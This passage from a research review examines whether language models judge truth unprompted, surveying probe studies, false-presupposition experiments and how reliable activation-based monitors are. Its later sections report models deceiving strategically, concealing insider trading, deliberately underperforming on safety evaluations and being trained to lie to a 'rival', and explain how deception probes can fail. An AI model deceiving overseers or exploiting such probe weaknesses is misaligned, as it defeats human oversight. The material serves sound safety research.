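A model could also use truth information without the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the J-space's ten strongest directions at each position, multi-step reasoning collapsed, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. According to Anthropic's summary, recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space either. So even if "false" is missing from the J-space after a false sentence, the model may still have encoded the error in another form.

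### A stored verdict or stored ingredients?

Two accounts could explain why a model correctly judges whether a statement is true when asked but otherwise seems not to use that information. It may determine whether the statement is true as it reads, but not use the result until asked. Or it may store only the information needed to judge the statement, such as a mismatch between Paris and Australia and the presence of "not", and combine it when the question arrives.

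The two accounts barely differ for "The city of Paris is in Australia". They differ more for negated sentences, and the probes on bare statements suggest that some models make the combination even when no question is asked. The OLMo 2 patch is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The Apertus results fit either account, since fine-tuning could have taught the model to read a verdict at the later tokens or to assemble one there.

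The ingredients account is more plausible for harder claims, such as the counts over five cities that Poulis and colleagues tested. Their probes could only partly recover the truth of these claims from bare statements, so a model that later judges them correctly probably does much of the evaluation after the question.

Even where a verdict is present, the model might work out the answer again instead of using it. An experiment could test this by making the verdict conflict with the information it was computed from. Suppose the activation at the end of "The city of Paris is not in Australia" contains *g* for "true" and −*m* for "city and country don't match", as in the earlier model of negation. A researcher could reverse only the truth part, changing *g* − *m* to −*g* − *m*, and then ask the model whether the statement is true. Changing the activation to *g* + *m* instead would reverse only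 the match.

| Change at the statement's tokens | If the answer uses a stored verdict | If the question triggers the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse truth, keep the match and "not" | The answer reverses | The answer stays the same |
| Reverse the match, keep truth and "not" | The answer stays the same | The answer reverses |

The question would have to come after the statement, with no examples or instructions before it. The researcher would have to hold the changed values in place through all the later layers, or the model could recompute the truth part from the match before the question had any effect. Random changes of the same size would show how much of the result came merely from disrupting the model. If the answer depended on both parts, the model would be using a stored verdict and also checking it again.

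Marks and Tegmark's steering experiment came close to the first row of the table, and the verdicts largely reversed. But labelled examples earlier in the prompt had already shown the model that a verdict was wanted. The test sentences were also plain translations, for which truth and match always agree.

A researcher could also replace the question with a task that depends on the statement, such as planning a trip to Paris. If reversing the truth part changed the plan, the model would be using its evaluation without being asked for a verdict, as in Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example.

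## Do models let false statements pass when nobody asks about them?

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for study resources on the fact that Beijing is the capital of Japan. If the chatbot supplies them without correcting the error, it may have accepted the statement as true, or it may have detected the error and not mentioned it. Activations are more direct evidence than answers of whether a model accepted a statement.

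### How one statement affects the next

*Truth-value judgment in language models* uses truth probes to measure how a premise changes the apparent truth of a later sentence. Some prompts open with a school science question, such as whether New York has its shortest day in December or June. They then call a premise, such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", correct or incorrect, and give an answer. Other prompts describe a picture that the model can't see, with a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" and a later sentence such as "The children are wet".

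The table shows the average probability of truth that a probe gave to sentences that follow logically from the premises before them. The model was Llama 2 7B, and the probe was trained on prompts without premises.

| Premise | Science facts | Picture descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Affirmed ("is correct") | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Denied ("is incorrect") | 0.54 | 0.61 |

On science facts, Llama 2 mostly relied on what the prompt said, so it tended to treat a premise as support only when the prompt affirmed it. A model that relies on its own knowledge should ignore the words "correct" and "incorrect", because New York is in the northern hemisphere whichever word the prompt uses.

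On pictures, denying the premise had the same effect as affirming it. The model had no picture to check, so its own knowledge can't explain this. The probabilities it gave to the word "correct" followed the same pattern (0.57 after an affirmed premise, 0.58 after a denied one and 0.49 with none). This resembles Gilbert's Hopi experiment, in which students who also couldn't check the claims remembered a sentence but forgot that it had been labelled false. But a mention of children and water may simply make "wet" more plausible, whatever the prompt says about the description.

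Irrelevant text also moved the scores of science sentences. Ignoring direction, the shift from unrelated premises was 79% as large as the shift from relevant ones, and the shift from strings of random characters was 68% as large.

The causal test is more informative about acceptance. In Llama 2 13B, the researchers shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards "false". Sentences that followed from those premises then looked less true, by up to about ten percentage points, and sentences that contradicted them looked more true. The model was therefore using the encoded truth of one statement to evaluate the next. Instruction training may make a model rely more on what the text asserts. In the later layers of OLMo 7B, the instruction-trained version was more sensitive than the base version to whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise. However, the prompts explicitly affirmed or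 denied every premise, which ordinary text seldom does.

### The same falsehood as a question and within a request

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compares how models respond to a false statement when a user asks whether it is true and when the user asks for something else. The researchers created 2,685 false statements across English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba by filling in exam questions with wrong answers. One prompt asked "Is the following statement true?" In another, a student asked for search terms or resources related to the statement, and in a third, a professor asked for academic papers. Some prompts also attributed the statement to a source, such as a textbook or a friend.

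Seven models answered, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An eighth model marked phrases in the answers that rejected or questioned the statement, which the study calls pushback, and phrases that praised or confirmed it. The pushback gap is how much more often a model pushes back when asked for a verdict than when asked for resources or papers. The gap was smallest in the two Qwen 3.5 models. All seven models' answers varied with who was asking and with the source of the statement, and a claim from a textbook got less pushback than one from a friend.

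Models often object to false statements without being asked. Across models and languages, 65.3% of responses to requests for resources or papers contained some pushback. The true rate of correction may be somewhat higher, because the count included only objections that a lay reader would recognise and left out answers that gave the right technical fact without mentioning the conflict.

The researchers usually put the statement at the end of the prompt, but they also tried putting it near the beginning or in the middle. Models still rejected it outright less often than when asked for a verdict. Because of causal attention, at least part of the difference in these versions probably arises at later tokens, where the model either evaluates the statement or uses what it has already worked out.

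### London, capital of France

A prompt can also presuppose a falsehood, taking it for granted without asserting it. The question "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" is about population but presupposes that London is the French capital. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested such prompts on Minerva-7B, a small model trained mainly on Italian and English. They presented a falsehood about each of 25 facts in five ways.

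Minerva accepted the falsehood for 18 of the 25 facts when the prompt presupposed it and asked about something else. It made far fewer errors when the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth: four with an appeal to a consensus, three with a made-up source, three with the falsehood stated as a premise and one with a leading question.

Davide and Collovà describe the question as identical in all five versions, but their London example asks for a population. The example therefore seems to change two things at once, since it makes the falsehood a presupposition and no longer asks for the truth. A prompt that asserted "London is the capital of France" and then asked how many people live there would separate the two changes.

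Davide and Collovà then looked for the right answers in the activations, using the word directions that Gurnee and colleagues introduced. For 25 of Minerva's 29 wrong answers, the right word was among the ten most active in the layers they examined. They conclude that the model knows the truth and suppresses it. But "Paris" could be active only because the prompt mentions France. The model could use the right word to help judge the presupposition, but the word's presence doesn't show that it has done so.

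For these 25 prompts, the researchers removed one direction at a time from the activations in layers 19 to 29 and had the model answer again.

| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Answers changed in any way |
|---|---|---|
| False word, such as "London" | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Right word | 0 | 12 |
| Random direction | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| Truth probe's direction | 0 | 3 |

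Two people judged the answers for the false word and the random direction without knowing which was which. Removing the false word also made three answers worse.

The controls show that the corrections depended on removing that particular word's direction. But removing a word's direction largely stops the model from writing it. When Davide and Collovà removed the right word's direction on prompts that Minerva had answered correctly, the right answer disappeared in 99 of 116 cases, and one output described the Mona Lisa's painter as "an Italian artist named Italian painter". The 11 corrections therefore show that the right answer was available once the wrong one was blocked, but not that Minerva had found the presupposition false.

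The result for the probe's direction is weaker than it looks. The probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy at layer 10, but only about 61% in the layers where Davide and Collovà removed its direction. Removing a signal that a premise is false also shouldn't make a model start correcting it. If Minerva uses that signal, removing it should make the model stop correcting falsehoods, so a better test would use prompts where it had corrected them. All these results come from one model with 7 billion parameters and a set of 25 facts.

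### Four explanations of silence

A model asked for the population of "London, the capital of France" may answer without comment because it doesn't know the capital of France. It may know the capital but not evaluate the presupposition, or evaluate it without the result affecting the answer. Or it may have learned in training to leave such errors alone because correcting them would be impolite or off task.

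| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| No knowledge | The model also gets the fact wrong when asked directly |
| No evaluation | The model knows the fact, but its activations carry no verdict on the statement |
| Evaluation without use | The activations carry a verdict, but changing it leaves the answer the same |
| Politeness or staying on task | The activations carry a verdict, and whether the model mentions the error depends on tone, status or instructions |

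Different explanations can be right for different statements, even in the same model. Most studies measure only models' answers, so they can test the first explanation much better than they can tell the other three apart.

### Silence about facts the model knows

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on the positions of German political parties. They asked about each position directly, once with "yes" as the right answer and once with "no". They also asked loaded questions, such as whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a national currency, a policy it did not support.

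GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 38.1% of its responses and went along with it in 41.4%, and the rest were unclear. Mistral rejected it in 10.4%. Each model answered every question three times, which gave six direct answers per fact. For facts where GPT-4o got at most one of the six right, it went along with the presupposition all three times on 85% of the loaded questions. For facts where it got all six right, it rejected the presupposition all three times on 53% of them.

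Lack of knowledge therefore explains why models let some false statements pass. But for almost half of the loaded questions about facts it knew well, GPT-4o failed to reject the falsehood in at least one response. Even when Mistral had answered all six direct questions correctly, its most common result was to go along with the falsehood every time.

### "Wait a minute"

*Pushback in a Haystack* offers some evidence that models have the knowledge but don't apply it. Most of the models tested reason in writing before they answer. The Qwen models actively checked what the user had said, and more than 95% of their reasoning texts contained the word "wait". The word appeared in 17.6% of the reasoning texts from Mistral Small 4, 5.9% of those from Gemma 4 E4B and 2.7% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

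The researchers then made models begin their output with "Wait a minute" when responding to requests for resources or papers. The models pushed back more, and in English some did so as much as when the prompt asked for a verdict. The phrase gives no information about whether the statement is true, so these models must already have had the knowledge to judge it. The phrase may have caused them to evaluate statements they would not otherwise have evaluated. However, people often write "wait" just before they object, so the phrase could also make an objection a more likely continuation. It led models to object to some true statements too, as a general push towards objecting would.

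*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) also found that most of 15 models relied heavily on explicit prompts to detect flawed premises. The models caught direct contradictions more easily than complex or procedural errors. Reasoning models wrote much longer responses when a premise was flawed, as they repeatedly tried to resolve the conflict. Human readers likewise slow down at errors they don't report. But longer responses don't necessarily show that a model identified the false premise, because a contradiction can make a problem harder to solve even if the solver never finds its source.

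### Does the model register errors that it doesn't correct?

In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that models detect errors but don't act on them. They gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then within a task. The task described the user's situation, specified the output and discouraged unsolicited commentary.

| Model | Corrected when alone | Corrected within a task |
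|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

Lack of knowledge can't explain these drops, since the models had corrected most of the claims when they appeared alone. Each claim could appear in up to ten tasks, and finding one in which the model stopped correcting it typically took one to four attempts. The right-hand column may therefore describe the task that was most effective at preventing corrections rather than a typical one. The claims presented alone may also have come without a question about truth, because the instructions for writing them called for an error inside a natural request. If so, the left-hand column shows how readily models object when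 nothing discourages them.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the task stopped the model from detecting the error, using 134 claims that Qwen3.5-9B corrected only when they appeared alone. The activations at the claim's tokens were nearly the same with and without the task, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. The claim's surprisal, which measures how improbable its wording is under the model, was also very similar (a correlation of 0.96). They conclude that the model detects the error in both cases.

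This shows that the task barely changed how the model processed the claim, but not that the model had evaluated the claim as false in either condition. Surprise reflects wording as well as truth, and Chen and colleagues didn't compare the false claims with matching true ones. With a cosine of 0.99, the activations can still differ by about 14% of their length, and that difference could include a change in the truth signal.

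Chen and colleagues restored some corrections by changing the model's activations. They subtracted the average activation for claims within tasks from the average for the same claims alone, and added the resulting "learned direction" while the model wrote its answer. Qwen3.5-9B then corrected 58.2% of the 134 claims, compared with 20.5% when they instructed it to check facts. In a separate comparison, the learned direction produced corrections in 50% of cases and a random direction in 10%. But the learned direction includes every difference between a prompt with a task and one without. Adding it may have made the model focus less on the task, rather than made it use an existing judgment of the claim in its answer. It also reduced the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 77.6% to 61.0%.

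### Politeness, instructions and authority

A simpler explanation for many of the missing corrections is that the models were following the prompt's instruction against unsolicited commentary. An experiment would have to drop that instruction to show the effect of the rest of the task.

Politeness is easiest to see in answers that object. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, 29.4% of responses to requests for resources or papers mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the figure was 60.1%. Most models tended to put the affirmation first. A model that calls a false claim "insightful" and later calls it an oversimplification has detected some problem with it, so a complete failure to evaluate the claim can't explain these answers.

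Such objections are easy to miss. Responses to these requests averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained pushback. In a test of the responses' effect, 300 people, 100 each for English, German and Chinese, rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading them. Among English and German speakers, only explicit rejection reliably made the statements seem less accurate. Even then, English speakers rated the statements inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, compared with 28.7% after indirect pushback alone. Among Chinese speakers, only responses that affirmed the statement and then questioned it indirectly had a significant corrective effect.

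Lachenmaier and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 89.5% of direct questions correctly when the right answer was "yes" but only 63.6% when it was "no". They compare this to the way people avoid contradicting each other to save face. It could also be a bias towards "yes", like the habit of guessing "true" that complicates the human experiments. GPT-4o rejected falsehoods about the far-right AfD more often than those about other parties, even where its knowledge was weak, so whether it objects doesn't depend only on what it knows.

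Models do sometimes dispute a user's statement without being asked, though. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) asked 15 models whether a user held a belief that the user had just stated. The models were right 54.4% of the time when the user's belief was false, compared with 80.7% when the false belief belonged to someone else. In one case, a user said they believed that Geoffrey Hinton had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and asked whether they believed it. GPT-4o answered no because, according to its outdated information, Hinton had not won. It judged the claim without being asked to, as the models tested by Nguyen and Salim did. The user's question repeated the disputed claim, whereas a request for London's population only mentions it in passing. Whether a model disputes a claim may depend as much on how central the claim is to the question as on politeness.

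The apparent authority of a source matters too. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added notes to trivia questions that gave a wrong answer, such as "According to the verified source, the answer is X". In every model tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro, seven of the eight, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that the model had got right without it. Kumar and Chopra varied the wording in the five open models, where a tentative suggestion had the least effect and a "verified" source the most. A user who claimed to be an expert usually had less influence than the source.

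These models accepted falsehoods even though the question asked for the right answer, so not being asked can't be the whole explanation. Deferring to a source can be reasonable, since a model's own information may be wrong or out of date. Kumar and Chopra also found that deference to sources and agreement with users are partly separate inside some models. In GPT-OSS-20B, removing a direction associated with the source note cut agreement with wrong sources by 77.5 percentage points but slightly increased agreement with wrong users. Training a model not to flatter its user may therefore do little to stop it from accepting a false document.

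In Wertgen and Richter's study, human readers slowed down more at an expert's error than at a novice's, whereas models object less when a claim comes from a textbook. These results are compatible because an error from a trusted source may be both more surprising and harder to contradict.

### The cost of checking every presupposition

One response is to tell models to look for false presuppositions. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested methods that do this and found that the ones that caught more false presuppositions generally did worse on ordinary questions, mainly because the models also rejected true presuppositions. On one set of questions, without outside documents, Llama 3 8B called 96% of the false presuppositions false, but it also called 77% of the true ones false. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 92%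 and 26%.

Wang and colleagues examined 100 real questions from chatbot users and found false presuppositions in about 13%. If each question has one presupposition, the chance that a presupposition rejected by Llama is really false is

0.13 × 0.96 / (0.13 × 0.96 + 0.87 × 0.77) = 0.16.

For Gemini it is 0.35. When Wang and colleagues weighted their results by the 13% figure, simply answering the question scored best overall.

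Models seem to object less often when nobody asks them to check, but those objections seem more reliable. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on requests for recommendations. They objected to 49.45% of flawed requests and only 0.55% of matching sound ones. At the same 13% rate of false premises, about 93% of these objections would be justified. The comparison is rough because the models and claims differ, but it suggests that models need stronger grounds to object unprompted than to answer "false" when told to check. Models may therefore sometimes stay silent because their threshold for objecting is high, rather than because they failed to evaluate the claim.

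A test also needs true statements. The 300 claims that Chen and colleagues used were all false, so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly. Their intervention could have raised scores partly by making models more willing to object to any claim, true or false.

### How Spinozan are these models?

Minerva's answers about presupposed falsehoods and the rise in pushback after "Wait a minute" both fit the Spinozan model, in which understanding a statement includes accepting it. But answers can't show whether the model accepted the falsehood first, because it could represent "London, capital of France" neutrally and still go along with it. Lachenmaier and colleagues describe a similar habit in people, which linguists call accommodation, where a listener adopts a speaker's assumption to keep the conversation going.

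The influence of sources fits poorly with Mandelbaum's view that belief is automatic. It fits better with the rival explanation that models follow a rule of thumb, "accept what you're told", and apply it more firmly when the source sounds reliable. Unlike the people in Mandelbaum's examples, models can drop the rule to some extent, but telling Qwen3.5-9B to check facts restored only about a fifth of its missing corrections.

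The picture descriptions come closest to testing whether a model can disregard a statement it has been told is false. Calling a premise incorrect did not reduce its effect on the next sentence, but the label came after the premise, and the model could not check either sentence.

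## Can a monitor rely on truth judgements the model was never asked to make?

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, including many claims that nobody asked them to judge. Suppose a user asks only for a delivery plan, and the model writes that the van carries 900 kilograms, that the depot opens at seven, and that 37 boxes and 15 boxes make 62. A monitor, a program that checks a model's work for errors or misconduct, has to find the wrong sum among many true statements. If the model evaluated the sum while writing it, the monitor might be able to read that judgement from the model's activations.

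### Probing, asking and reading for doubt

A monitor can run a truth probe at the tokens of each claim as the model writes it. This takes almost no extra compute, because the model already produces the activations the probe uses. But nobody has asked the model to judge the claim, so the probe can detect a judgement only if the model evaluates claims by default.

The monitor can instead append a question such as "Is the sum above correct?" and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The model can evaluate the sum as it processes the question, so asking can expose an error that it didn't evaluate as it wrote. Each claim requires an extra query, and the monitor should ask in a copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't affect the rest of the plan.

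The monitor can also read the model's written reasoning for signs of doubt, such as "perhaps" or "let me double-check". This works without access to activations, but the model has to evaluate the claim unprompted, as with probing, and the result also has to affect its wording.

### Probes on the model's own answers

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared probing a model with asking it, using four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions freely, and a probe predicted whether each answer was correct. Earlier researchers had often probed the last token of the reply. Orgad and colleagues also probed the words that decide whether the answer is right, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The table gives AUROCs for Mistral 7B Instruct.

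| Method | Trivia | Common-sense reasoning | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The prompts asked the model to answer but not to judge whether the answer was true, so the probes picked up information that the model had computed without being asked. The signal was strong right after the question, faded during the reply and peaked at the answer. A monitor that reads the wrong token could miss it.

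On kinds of task they weren't trained on, the probes rarely did better than a simple check of how much probability the model had given to its own words. They transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. Since reasoning mixes arithmetic, recalled facts and inference, a monitor might need several probes.

Long answers are closer to the monitoring problem because they mention names, dates and citations in passing. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect when a model had made up such details. In Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Training small additions to the model along with the probe raised the figure to 0.90,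 but that gain is weak evidence that the model evaluates truth by default, since the extra training may have taught it to do so. The labels came from another model with web search. In a test with planted errors, this labelling method missed about a fifth of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered details.

### Intermediate results in long reasoning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied models trained to reason at length. They split each model's reasoning wherever it wrote something like "wait" or "alternatively", and used another model to extract the intermediate answer from each part and label it right or wrong. A probe then predicted the label from the activations at the part's last token. Its AUROC was mostly above 0.7, and above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on competition problems. The signal was much weaker in a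 model that had not been trained to reason at length.

In one model with 8 billion parameters, a probe could partly predict, before the model had written an intermediate answer, whether that answer would be right. The probe was 69% accurate halfway through a part and 79% at its best. But about 77% of the model's intermediate answers were right, so calling them all correct would have done nearly as well as the probe at its best. The AUROC of 0.84 for completed answers is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what share of the answers are right.

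These intermediate answers are candidates for the final answer, so the task itself gives the model a reason to check them. It may be less likely to check a detail it mentions once, such as a van's weight limit. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to testing single claims. The method averages the activations over each step of a medical argument and tracks how the average changes from layer to layer. In the middle and late layers, the changes were more erratic when a step contained a factual error, even among steps of similar complexity.

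Finding the step that ruined an answer is harder than predicting that the answer is wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) restarted Qwen3 models several times from successive points in their working on hard maths problems, to find the step after which a model almost never reached the right answer. A probe trained on whether final answers were right had an AUROC of 0.81. But in the 8-billion-parameter model, it gave at least a 50% chance of being right to 81% of the attempts that a single step had ruined. No single probe located the ruinous step better than a rule that used only the length of the working and always guessed a late step.

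This is an imperfect test of truth probes, because a model can also spoil its reasoning by choosing a method that can't work, without writing anything false. But it suggests that anyone monitoring individual claims should label individual claims, since a probe trained on final answers learns something other than whether each claim is true.

### Hard problems and confident mistakes

A probe can predict a model's errors just by detecting hard questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's activations at the end of a question, before it answered. Probes trained on a different model's activations for the same questions usually predicted the first model's success about as well. On questions that only one of the two models got right, probes on the first model's own activations predicted its success slightly better for factual questions, but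 no better for maths.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report an AUROC of 0.95 for a probe on Qwen2.5-3B's maths reasoning. To control for difficulty, they compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The probe's average scores for the two groups differed by 0.55 standard deviations, or an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores are normally distributed. Much of the 0.95 may therefore come from separating easy problems from hard ones. The comparison could understate the probe's ability, because attempts at problems that a model only sometimes solves may be unusually hard to classify. In a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the difference was not significant, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts.

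Confident mistakes are a separate weakness. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu had four models answer questions, then asked them in a separate turn whether they believed each answer was correct. Lu trained probes to detect correctness from activations taken before the model read the second question. The probes tended to score wrong answers that the model endorsed higher than right answers that it rejected. The AUROCs for this reversed ranking ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 when Lu trained the probes on maths questions and tested them on film questions, or the other way round.

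So the activations already carried information about the verdict the model would give later. The model may have been evaluating truth by default, or the activations may only reflect how committed it was to its answer. Either way, a monitor built on such a probe would tend to miss errors the model would defend.

### What asking adds

A model's yes-or-no answer can leave out much of the information it has about whether a claim is true. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. The lead of "yes" over "no" was still generally larger for valid conclusions, and its size separated valid from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for an internal probe. Moving the cutoff between "yes" and "no" raised accuracy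 from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the lead shrank to 0.008.

A monitor that asks questions should therefore compare these leads across many claims instead of accepting each answer as given. But a bad cutoff can't explain why asking did so poorly in the experiments by Orgad and colleagues, because AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff.

In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) tried a less direct request. They interrupted models during maths reasoning and had them write a question about their own working. A probe predicted final success best when it used activations from both before and after the question, so writing the question seems to have brought out information that the earlier activations alone didn't provide. Using that information was harder. The answer to the question, usually written by another copy of the same model, was as likely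 to spoil good working as to fix bad working.

### Doubt in the text

Models often give wrong answers without any sign of doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. Yuan and colleagues found almost no hedging in either correct or incorrect maths reasoning. When they asked the model to rate its confidence out of five, which is evaluation on request, its ratings averaged 4.55 when it was wrong and 4.87 when it was right.

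Tentative wording may be more useful to a monitor in some kinds of reasoning than in others. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) reports that words like "might" and "could" were more common in incorrect reasoning. But models differ in their habits, such as how often they write "wait". *SELFDOUBT* (2026) deals with this by building a separate list of hedging and checking words for each model.

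Text can also reveal errors through features that have little to do with doubt. Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier on eleven text features, including how often the model backtracked and how long its sentences were. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.77, not far below the probe's 0.81. A monitor without access to activations may therefore detect errors better than the results on hedging suggest.

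### From text the model writes to text it reads

Most of these results concern text that the model wrote itself. An agent also reads web pages, tool results and messages from other models. When it reads this text, its activations lack the traces that choosing an answer leaves.

Chat training also changes how a model processes its own text. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B read replies that it and four other models had written to the same prompts. The chat version was more certain about each next token when it read its own replies, whereas the base version was about equally certain whichever model had written them. A probe trained on a model's own text might depend on features that are weaker or absent when the model reads other text.

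A model's own mistakes tend to be ones it finds plausible, while a document may contain errors that the model would never make and could easily detect. A probe could therefore do better or worse on text that the model only reads than on the model's own. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on one model could detect invented details in other models' text. But models with similar training may invent similar details, so this result doesn't show how well the probes would do on documents written by people.

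### Probes for deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried to detect when a model intends to deceive. Natarajan and colleagues describe the probe as learning to tell an instruction to be honest from an instruction to deceive. It reached AUROCs above 0.96 in tests where models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. However, it sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and later researchers found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

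Natarajan and colleagues used the same pair of instructions to train a probe on Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC was 0.984 on one set of explicitly requested lies, but only 0.374 on a set where the prompt pressured the model to contradict facts it had learned. A probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697 on that set, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

Deception probes can work even if the model hasn't evaluated the claim itself. A model can write "37 + 15 = 62" in good faith, and a good deception probe would miss that error. It can also mislead someone using only true statements, which a good truth probe would miss.

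### The ally and the rival

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu shows that a poor choice of training examples can make a probe score below chance on a deceptive model. Such a score therefore does not by itself show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

Jayabahu used a simple game. The prompt states that an access flag is set to 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for its value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

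| User | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With an ally, the prescribed answer always matches the true value. If a researcher fits a probe only on those trials, the labels are the same for both, so the training data can't show which one the probe measures. With a rival, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true value, so a probe with an AUROC of *a* for the true value has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer.

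Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to the rival every time. At the final layer, a probe fitted only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value on rival trials, so it detected the prescribed answer almost perfectly (0.994). A probe fitted on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 for the true value on the same activations. It was also fitted on about twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials, so separating the true value from the prescribed answer may not account for all of the improvement.

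A more serious caveat is that the prompt states the flag's value, so the successful probe may have read a retained copy of the prompt rather than an evaluation. In another version, the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial could read a stated value by layer 4, but on the queue trials it stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000. This counts against simple copying, but none of the models tested on this version lied reliably.

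Validating probes on honest cases can't reveal the ambiguity. In Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu found two probes that were perfectly accurate on ally trials but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

A monitor of ordinary reasoning could have this problem too. In honest, competent work, the true claim is usually also the one the task calls for, so a probe could learn to detect either. The two differ when, for example, a prompt rewards the model for arguing that an unsafe bridge is safe. Probes trained only on plain sentences about cities have a similar flaw.

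### How many alarms would be right?

Even a very accurate monitor can raise many false alarms when false claims are rare. Suppose a model writes 10,000 claims, of which 2% are false. The monitor catches 95% of the false claims and wrongly flags 1% of the true ones. It then raises 190 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so the share of alarms that are right is

190 / (190 + 98) = 66%.

The monitor also misses ten false claims. If a piece of reasoning contains 50 true claims and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

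These assumptions are generous. If the scores for true and false claims follow normal distributions with the same spread, a probe needs an AUROC of about 0.998 to catch 95% of false claims with 1% false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 would catch only about 30% of false claims, and about 38% of its alarms would be correct. Such a monitor could still help choose which claims to check by other means, but its alarms would be a poor reason to stop the model automatically.

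### Testing a monitor before relying on it

Developers should train and test a probe on passages that don't ask the model to judge truth, with each claim labelled true or false. Good results on true-or-false questions may not carry over to these passages, since asking the model to judge can change the truth direction. They should also report results separately for text the model wrote and text it only read.

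The test claims should range from single facts to sums with several operations, since truth is harder to decode from bare statements that take more steps to check. Comparing the probe's scores on right and wrong attempts at the same problem would show whether it does more than recognise hard problems. A classifier that uses only the text should be tested on the same data. When Villuri and colleagues let models write free-form answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness on new tasks at least as well as probes did. A high AUROC alone therefore doesn't show that the monitor needs access to activations.

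The test also needs negated claims, such as "The depot does not open at seven", and cases where the truth differs from what the task calls for. As Jayabahu points out, developers may have no labelled lies from a model that they haven't yet caught lying. They could produce some by telling the model to deceive, but probes trained on instructed deception can fail to detect spontaneous deception.

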